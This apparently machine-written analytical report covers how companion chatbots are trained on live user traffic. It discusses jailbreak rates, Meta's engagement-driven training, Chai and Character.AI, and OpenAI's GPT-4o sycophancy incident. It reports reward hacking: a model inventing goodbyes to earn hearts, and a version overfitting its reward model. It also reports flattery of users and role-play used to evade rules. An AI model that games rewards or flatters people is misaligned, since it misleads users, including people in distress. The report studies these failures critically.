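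Early jailbreaks usually relied on pretending. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), all but two of the prompts studied did so, typically by giving ChatGPT a role. A companion product invites every user to pretend in the same way.

### Where role-play becomes rule-breaking

A jailbreak and an innocent game can begin with the same request to play a character, so a company often can't tell them apart at the start. A request to play a villain may come from a thriller writer who wants menacing dialogue or from someone who wants the character to reveal forbidden information. A villain's threats are harmless inside a story, but working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous when a fictional chemist gives them. Some fiction is also objectionable in itself. Fortune, reporting on uncensored role-play sites, found that experts had trouble classifying fictional child sexual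 abuse content legally or ethically.

Automated tools often misclassify fiction as hostility. Even among the messages that both of Zeng and colleagues' methods flagged, only 35% were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others were erotica and role-play full of profanity.

Character.AI's dispute with its users over sexual role-play shows how hard it is to decide who counts as an attacker. When TIME profiled Shazeer in 2023, a petition to remove the site's filter had 123,000 signatures. Users had created more than 18 million characters, many of them racy or explicitly sexual. The company used AI to detect sexual conversations as they happened and cut off those that went too far, which the magazine compared to whack-a-mole. Shazeer said that users looking for porn "need to do it somewhere else". The site admitted users from age 13, or 16 in the European Union, which was a strong reason to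 restrict sexual content.

Carefully worded requests from people who only wanted to continue a love story could look like jailbreaks in a log. If the company trained its model to refuse everything similar, the model would probably refuse innocent romance too, much as AI Dungeon's filter blocked talk of an old laptop. If the company instead trained on users' approval when the filter failed, it would reward the model for breaking the rule.

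Companies also change their rules. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adult users of ChatGPT, and Sam Altman defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). After a change like this, requests the company once labelled as violations become legitimate, and a model trained on the old labels would wrongly refuse them.

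### Compared with organised testing

Companies can also pay people to attack their models or invite the public to do so at organised events, but everyday consumer chat probably yields more attempts. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If one in every 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt, that would be 1.8 million attempts a week. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used 78,449 conversations from two public testing events at the hacker conference DEF CON, in 2023 and 2024. In a sample the researchers read, most conversations weren't jailbreak attempts, since many participants were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the system. A large contest with prizes could draw far more attempts than these events.

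Paid workers can produce many conversations, but they represent a narrow range of people. Zheng and colleagues list an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness in which 143 people account for 338,704 conversations, or nearly 2,400 each. The 210,000 users of Zheng and colleagues' own website averaged fewer than five each. Only some of the Anthropic conversations were attacks, but such a small group is unlikely to think of everything the website's users would.

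It is harder to say which source yields more skilled attempts. Creo and colleagues compared nearly 104,000 conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. They found very little difference between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, and mostly small differences between general users and specialist communities, and concluded that users rarely get beyond the complexity of normal conversation. This is weak evidence about skill, because they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever a classifier scored the user's side as toxic. That method would count an insult but miss a polite, ingenious request for malicious software. The 28 accounts used to refine jailbreaks for months are better evidence that consumer products attract some skilled attackers. Organised testing still has an advantage on specialised dangers, because a company can hire a chemist or a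 security expert rather than rely on having one among its users.

Organised testing can also provide much clearer labels, because an organiser can set a forbidden goal in advance and record whether each attempt reached it. Researchers studying consumer chat have to work out the goal afterwards. For *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled real conversations by hand and found they needed an extra label for harmless-looking text that users had written to trick the chatbot. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues judged the labels in Shen and colleagues' collection inaccurate and redid them by hand. Three people who checked a sample for the original study had agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement shows only that they applied the same definition consistently.

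Consumer traffic has the advantage of staying current. A jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month of their 2023 data initially missed 0.2% of attacks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. A company that watches its own traffic can collect new jailbreaks as they spread, while the results of a one-off testing event soon go out of date.

Tests of agents can have the clearest labels, because an organiser can check whether the agent sent the money or deleted the file without interpreting anyone's tone. Ordinary chat provides little practice against attacks on agents, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, while the user may have asked only for a summary.

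## Engineering reports: training a social chatbot on its own traffic

Few companies explain how they train social chatbots on their users' conversations. The most detailed account is Meta's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI Studio, a product that lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta tested the first seven versions mostly in-house, opened the product to the general public on July 29, 2024, and released eight more versions by the following spring.

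The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. Nobody can train a model on engagement directly, because no formula connects a small change in the model's weights to the number of people who return the next day. The team therefore trained the chatbot against reward models that estimated which replies people would find engaging, then ran A/B tests to see whether actual engagement rose.

### Choosing and labelling conversations

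Meta had far more conversations than it could use, so the team cut them down in three steps. It first removed text that failed its privacy and safety checks. It then converted the rest into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and discarded near-duplicates. Finally, it balanced the samples by language, region, conversation length and what users were trying to do. At least 10% of the samples had to be conversation openings, and no character could supply more than 3%.

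The resulting sample is more useful for training than a random one, but it reflects what people do less accurately. The safety check matters most for the idea of a testing ground, because it probably removes many of the most hostile and disturbing conversations before anyone can label them. Nie and colleagues don't report what share of conversations it removes. They list internal safety data as part of the training data and describe feedback from staff and contractors as the main source for safety work. Public traffic supplied variety and information about users' preferences.

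Paid annotators then judged replies, some by reading existing conversations and others by chatting with a character and judging it turn by turn. They ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, answered questions about quality and rewrote bad replies. The two questions that stayed in use throughout were whether a reply was a false refusal and whether it was "templated", meaning it repeated a stock phrase or pattern. In a separate exercise, annotators mildly challenged characters to see whether they would stay in role.

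People often disagreed about which reply was more engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training a reward model on such judgments raised its accuracy from 67% to between 71% and 73% on pairs where all three agreed. Against the label of one annotator picked at random, its accuracy barely changed from 59%. Much of what makes a reply engaging seems to be personal taste, which limits how well any single reward model can represent millions of users.

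### Scoring replies

The team trained two kinds of reward model on the rankings. A pointwise model scores each reply separately. Let x be the conversation so far together with the character's instructions, y_c the reply the annotator chose and y_r the one they rejected. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

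The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the chosen reply scores one point higher than the other, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training adjusts the scores more when the model ranked the replies wrongly.

A pairwise model reads both replies together and produces one number, s. Let t be 1 if the annotator preferred the first reply and 0 if they preferred the second. The loss is then

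loss = −[t log σ(s) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(s))].

The team trained the chatbot with the pointwise reward model and evaluated it with both reward models, since a chatbot that exploited a flaw in one might still score badly on the other.

Reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 55% of the live-chat comparisons in the late-December batch, little better than chance. Adding that batch to the training data raised agreement to 67%. A company therefore can't collect preferences once and rely on them for long. This doesn't show that people's tastes shift every month, because the chatbot and the annotators' tasks had both changed in the meantime.

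The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. The loss has the same form as the pairwise loss, with t equal to 1 if the user took that action and 0 otherwise.

These predictions were poor guides to quality. Users tended to ignore a clarifying question and reward the answer that followed, so a model trained on thumbs-up favoured wordy answers over useful questions. Users also gave approval at the end of conversations, when they were saying thanks and good night, which taught the model to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative signals differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict approval by recognising the activity without judging the reply.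 A user's mood earlier in the conversation also affected the scores.

Meta therefore kept user signals out of reinforcement learning. It used only predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, as extra scores when choosing examples for the chatbot to imitate. Its main reward came from paid annotators, even though millions of users were reacting for free.

### Turning scores into a new model

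The team chose those examples by rejection sampling. For each prompt from recent traffic, it picked a suitable model from a pool, generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one if its score reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 2, for example, a prompt whose best reply scored 1.9 would yield no training example. The pool included models with 405 billion parameters, although the public talked to a cheaper one with 70 billion.

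The team started with Meta's Llama 3.1 model and trained it to imitate these examples, along with safety data, image requests and general material from Llama's own training. They then made urgent fixes to safety and style with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning came last. In the method Meta settled on, a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the chatbot writes several replies to the same prompt and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Let q be a reply's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the others. Leaving out a correction for running the work on many machines, training tries to maximise the average of

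min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D_KL.

The clip function holds q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good reply more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not raise the objective any further in that update. D_KL measures how far the chatbot has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. In an A/B test, GRPO increased engagement breadth by 1.52% over the version of DPO Meta had used before.

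Each round of this training concerned only the next reply to a fixed conversation. A reply that cheers someone up tonight but makes them more dependent next month would get the same score as one that only cheers them up.

In one experiment, the team trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest model and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts produced 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is good evidence that running a live product helps a company train its next model, at least when the goal is to keep people talking.

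Companion conversations can also distort the selection of prompts. The team wanted to concentrate on prompts that the chatbot handled badly, so it first picked those with the lowest average scores. But long conversations scored low whatever the quality of the reply, so this method picked four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Picking prompts whose replies varied widely in score worked better.

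A chatbot can pick up habits from old conversations even when the reward doesn't favour them. Meta's team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps because it copied the style of earlier turns. The team had to clean the conversations too.

### How Meta measures engagement

Breadth measures how regularly people use the product, and depth measures how much the people who use it write. For a seven-day test with n users, let D_i be the number of days on which user i was active, S_i the number of messages that user sent, and A_i equal to 1 if the user sent anything and 0 otherwise. Then

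breadth = (1/n) × Σ (D_i / 7)

depth = Σ S_i / Σ A_i

lift = 100 × (result for the new model / result for the old model − 1).

Suppose each group has four people. In the group with the old model, one person is active on five days and sends 60 messages, another is active on two days and sends 20, and two never open the product. Breadth is 7/28, or 0.25, and depth is 80/2, or 40. The group with the new model is the same except that a third person is active on one day and sends four messages. Breadth rises to 8/28, a lift of 14.3%, but depth falls to 84/3, or 28, a lift of −30%, although nobody wrote less. If the new model had instead driven away the person who sent 20 messages, depth would have risen by half, so each figure needs to be read alongside the other.

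Meta normally gave 10% of traffic the new model and another 10% the current one.

### What the versions gained and lost

The table shows the eight versions released after the public launch. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's for the same prompt. An asterisk marks a lift whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
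|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.38% | 3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (Sep 2024) | 1.73%* | 1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (Sep 2024) | 2.09%* | 3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (Oct 2024) | 4.47%* | 18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (Nov 2024) | 0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | 2.12%* | 19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (Feb 2025) | 8.8%* | 11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (Mar 2025) | 0.41% | 5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

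Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight models had positive lift in breadth and seven had positive lift in depth. Only six improved on both, and only four did so by a statistically clear margin. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

The depth results are still large. If each version replaced the one before and every gain lasted, they would compound to about 74% more messages per active user. A one-week test can't show that the gains lasted, since people may write more just because a character has changed. Some of the gains also came mostly from image features rather than conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation, which accounts for essentially all of its 1.7% gain in breadth, and version 10's gain came mainly from letting characters send images unprompted.

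Characters became much better at following their instructions, with violations falling from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The rate was already down to 7.5% in version 7, before the public launch, so most of the improvement came from the work of paid annotators and internal testers. On a broader set of tests that ran to version 15, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16%.

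False refusals on prompts from user traffic fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, after a low of 14.9% in version 14, according to the team's full table of results. In its discussion, the team describes a fall from over 20% to under 5% and doesn't explain the difference. Both sets of figures show the chatbot refusing fewer harmless requests.

Public traffic helped the team find ordinary faults. The chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the team built training data from those failures. On a deliberately hard test, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team also cut the rate of endless repetitive replies in live use by 57.8%.

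The model lost some ability in other subjects. Version 7 scored 50.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0 for its base model. On MBPP, a test of basic programming, it scored 66.6 compared with 86.0. By version 14 the MATH score had recovered to 58.7, but the MBPP score had dropped to 55.8. General knowledge held up well, and the score on one broad exam ended slightly above the base model's. Shazeer had hoped that building a friend would force his company to make its models smarter. Meta's experience is evidence that this doesn't happen by itself, because the team had to mix general training data back in to limit the losses.

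### Version 12

The reward model scored version 12's replies to user prompts higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, but the depth of user engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth barely changed. On internal prompts, version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They say the chatbot had moved towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not score reliably. Meta detected this reward hacking because it could compare the score with results from a second set of prompts and from real users.

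The team then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for this limit is thin. The team reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. Version 12 differed from both in having a gap of 27 points between its two win rates, compared with 11 points for version 14 and 3 for version 11. A large gap may be the better warning sign, though one failure is too few to establish either rule.

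### Training on hearts

Another team at Meta did use user signals directly in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can attach a heart to a reply but do so for only about 0.1% of replies, often in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing.

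The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. A share of hearted replies ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This doesn't show that better replies caused users to give hearts or to return, because people who already like a product may be more likely to do both.

The researchers trained a classifier to estimate P[Love], the probability that a reply would get a heart, from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They used a million examples and raised the proportion with hearts to 10% to give the classifier enough positive cases. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it ranked the hearted reply higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts. It was poor at distinguishing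 true replies from false ones.

Training combined this classifier with a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness weight was always 0.7 and the safety weight 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Each reward model had its own prompts: hostile ones for safety, ordinary user traffic for hearts, and a mixture of annotators' prompts and user traffic for helpfulness. Han and colleagues found this matching important. A possible drawback is that when a prompt for hearts came from someone in distress, training would have scored the reply only on its appeal.

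Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The first row of results below shows the reported percentages as hearts per million replies.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
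| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one, but the larger gain is only 280 more hearts per million replies. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

Role-play, relationship support and casual companionship had the largest increases, so the signal had the most influence in these conversations. It mainly affected the tone of replies, which became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

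The increase in "bye" was reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one case a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye again each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which makes their replies worse when a user has just said they are having a bad day.

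Hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom reward a refusal, so the classifier gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly. The team kept hostile users' data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Meta's earlier BlenderBot project had instead filtered out or discounted suspicious feedback.

Despite the safety reward, violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Han and colleagues give no margin of error and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise violations further. The loss of helpfulness is clearer, since it grew from about 4% to 16% as the weight increased. Their summary that the method raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" therefore overstates the results for the aggressive version,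 which produced the 28% increase in hearts.

The researchers suggest rewarding a reply for hearts only when it also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving but not in the middle of a conversation. They had not tested this.

### Chai and Character.AI

Chai, a small company whose app offers AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, published a similar method two years earlier in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The goal was to make people talk longer and return more often. The chatbot was a small open model that Chai had trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

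They took labels from users' behavior, without paying anyone. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent enough further messages. With a cut-off of two, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation counted as successes and the last two as failures, even if the user stopped because dinner was ready or because they felt better and went to sleep. In another version, a reply failed if the user pressed the button to regenerate it.

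A reward model learned to predict these labels from past conversations. For each user message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. Chai Research describes the work on its blog as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but these experiments did not change the chatbot's weights, only which reply users saw.

The company compared three labels over 30 days, testing each on a separate group of new users. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30, and all figures are relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

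| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three for bringing people back. So even for a company that cares only about its own business, conversation length is a poor proxy for whether people want another conversation. Rewarding hearts made Meta's assistant say goodbye too early, whereas rewarding continuation would train a chatbot to avoid saying goodbye.

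Chai's results show why a small company would value its traffic. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. The published paper leaves a few results blank, but its main comparisons include margins of error and are based on large groups of real users.

Chai later applied the same standard to whole models. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compared a mixture of three fairly small models with a much larger OpenAI model, using engagement and retention over 30 days. Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, later reported that Chai had cut its test cycles from three or four weeks to three or four hours and was deploying more than 100 models a week. A test that short can measure whether people keep typing, but not 30-day retention.

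Character.AI has published much less about its methods. Statsig's *How Character.ai scales AI entertainment with AI experimentation* quotes one of Character.AI's data scientists calling live experiments "the tiebreaker" between models. Character.AI had run more than 500 experiments that year, though some tested prices and page designs. Statsig sells the testing software, so its account is partly an advertisement, but it is consistent with what Character.AI wrote elsewhere.

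*Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarises an August 2025 post in which Character.AI reported results for open models it had adapted with imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning. Time spent rose by 22%, sessions by 13% and retention among light users by 14%. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the company also trained its own family of models, partly by reinforcement learning on user feedback, and gave them an optional component for judging whether a user's message was safe. Neither summary gives the size of the test groups, the reward or the margins of error, so the percentages are much weaker evidence than Meta's or Chai's results.

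Character.AI continued in this way into autumn 2026. In *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), it presented two new chat styles that it said user feedback had shaped, including one for people who wanted shorter replies. Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) reports that the company is now bankrupt, so getting users to spend more time on a product evidently doesn't guarantee that the business survives.

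### Safety filters and users' wellbeing

Meta says automatic classifiers in AI Studio check characters when users create or change them, messages during conversations, and traffic before it enters training. The system rejects a new character if it fails any required safety rule and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer. During a conversation, it blocks prompts and replies that it classifies as unsafe. A new model must also pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

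Nie and colleagues track false refusals, preachiness, emojis and walls of text from version to version, but they don't report how often these filters miss something or how often the chatbot gave unsafe replies. Readers therefore can't tell whether the chatbot became more or less safe as it became more engaging. The table of safety violations from Han and colleagues shows that Meta can make such a comparison and that the results are sometimes unfavorable.

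Nie and colleagues also never measure wellbeing, though they name it as one of the product's purposes, alongside entertainment and social connection. Their closest measure is the share of the chatbot's replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. That share could rise even while users felt worse. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who enjoy a conversation will stay longer, but they don't test this against anything users said about their lives.

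The companies had already assigned large groups of users to different models at random, so they could have measured wellbeing without much difficulty by asking a sample from each group about loneliness, sleep or whether they regretted the time they spent chatting. A week might be too short to detect a change, but Chai followed its groups for 30 days.

Averages also don't show which users sent the extra messages. If 100 active users send 50 messages each in a week, a 19.4% gain in depth is 970 more messages. Everybody might have sent about ten more, or five people might have sent 194 more each while the other 95 sent the same number as before. Meta's measure would be identical in both cases, though the five heavy users would be the ones to worry about.

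## Company disclosures: what consumer use revealed that testing had missed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too heavily. OpenAI later explained how the update had passed its checks, and reporters interviewed many of the staff involved, so this is one of the best-documented cases of the public finding a fault that a company's tests had missed.

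### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

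A simplified formula shows how this can happen. Let r_p be a reply's score on the primary signal, r_u its score on the user signal, and w_p and w_u the weights that the company gives them:

total reward = w_p × r_p + w_u × r_u.

In a hypothetical example, the primary signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training will push the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed. The same kind of reversal can happen with any mixture of rewards.

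OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The thumbs ratings are the most likely main cause, but OpenAI said its assessment was preliminary and didn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI checks a new version with automated tests of ability and behaviour, conversations with experienced staff, safety tests, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used in the launch decision measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so a model could pass them even if it praised a well-meaning person's terrible plan.

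The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then judged it by those ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Meta noticed the fault in its version 12 because engagement fell while the reward score rose, whereas users in OpenAI's test preferred the model trained with the new reward.

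Some staff who had talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the test had liked it, and later said this was the wrong call.

In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, which staff called HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both may be true if the company doesn't count the Slack discussion as testing, but OpenAI's account alone gives the impression that the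 testers had only a vague unease.

The two accounts also differ on what the company saw in HH. Four employees told the reporters that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to HH daily, and the rate of return had become an important measure by then. OpenAI mentioned only "usage patterns" in general. A company describing its own failure can leave out commercial considerations, which in this case help explain why it overrode the staff's doubts.

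### How quickly OpenAI corrected it

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flawed version was therefore live for about five days, including about three before OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery. People in the A/B test had encountered the problem earlier.

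In Christiano's terms, the delay k was a few days, rather than the one to three months that retraining might take, because OpenAI could go back to an older model. Users also found the fault ridiculous and complained in public straight away, which also helped. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

But a rollback removes only what the latest version added. OpenAI returned to a late-March version that staff called GG, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman acknowledged had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, so people may have used a noticeably sycophantic model for more than four months, depending on how well the company's interim fixes worked.

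In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

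OpenAI could also have learned some of this earlier. In 2020, the friendship app Replika ran on its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Public release revealed how common and serious the problem was, but people in the field already knew it existed.

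### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised a series of changes after the rollback. Outsiders can see that it carried out some of them:

- OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added tests of mental health and emotional reliance to its standard review before release. This shows that it now measures such problems, which is easier than holding back a popular model because of them.
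- It said it would build sycophancy tests into the launch process. It later reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so it evidently measures the trait.
- It said it would check more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the published description of how they should behave. OpenAI now has models search old conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. Those conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. The method is good at finding replies that annoy people, but it would probably miss flattery that they enjoy.
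- It promised to announce even subtle updates and to describe their known limitations. For an update of October 3, 2025, OpenAI published test results comparing the old and new versions, though more than three weeks after the launch.
- It promised a choice of personalities. Users can now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth.
- It said it might let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. Its later posts on sensitive conversations don't mention one.

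### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers who objected. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently retire the model on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share would be about 800,000 people if applied to the 800 million who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025.

Some GPT-4o users were distraught when OpenAI first removed the model. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 X posts from that week, the Free Press Journal reported. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. A petition to keep the model attracted more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Other users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,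 *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). People who post or sign petitions tend to be the most upset, so these figures don't show how a typical GPT-4o user felt. OpenAI said some paying users had wanted the model for creative work as well as its warmth.

The protests show that a companion chatbot can be harder to correct after release than a spreadsheet program, because its users may be attached to the trait the company wants to remove. The longer such a fault remains, the more people will object when the company fixes it.

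The protests also influenced the next models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that it didn't aim to hold people's attention. These aims are compatible, since people can return every day without staying long. But six months after the April update, the company was again under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing.

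### How many users are in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains OpenAI's first published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency. The table adds headcounts that the newsletter Platformer calculated from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
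|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The share in the second row also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thinking. At July 2025's volume of 18 billion messages a week, that share would be 9 million messages a week. One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would not give the number of people in distress.

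Errors matter more because the category is rare, as with Anthropic's count of affective conversations. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had no signs of psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The system must also miss some people who are ill. The estimates show that ChatGPT regularly talks to very large numbers of people in serious trouble, but not whether that number is rising or whether ChatGPT made anybody worse. The shares could be much higher on a companion product.

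Users' ratings don't help much in judging replies to someone who is delusional or suicidal, so OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers, rated replies or advised on policy. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5 and measured the result in three ways.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
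| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Fewer undesired replies in real use than the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Automated test score, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

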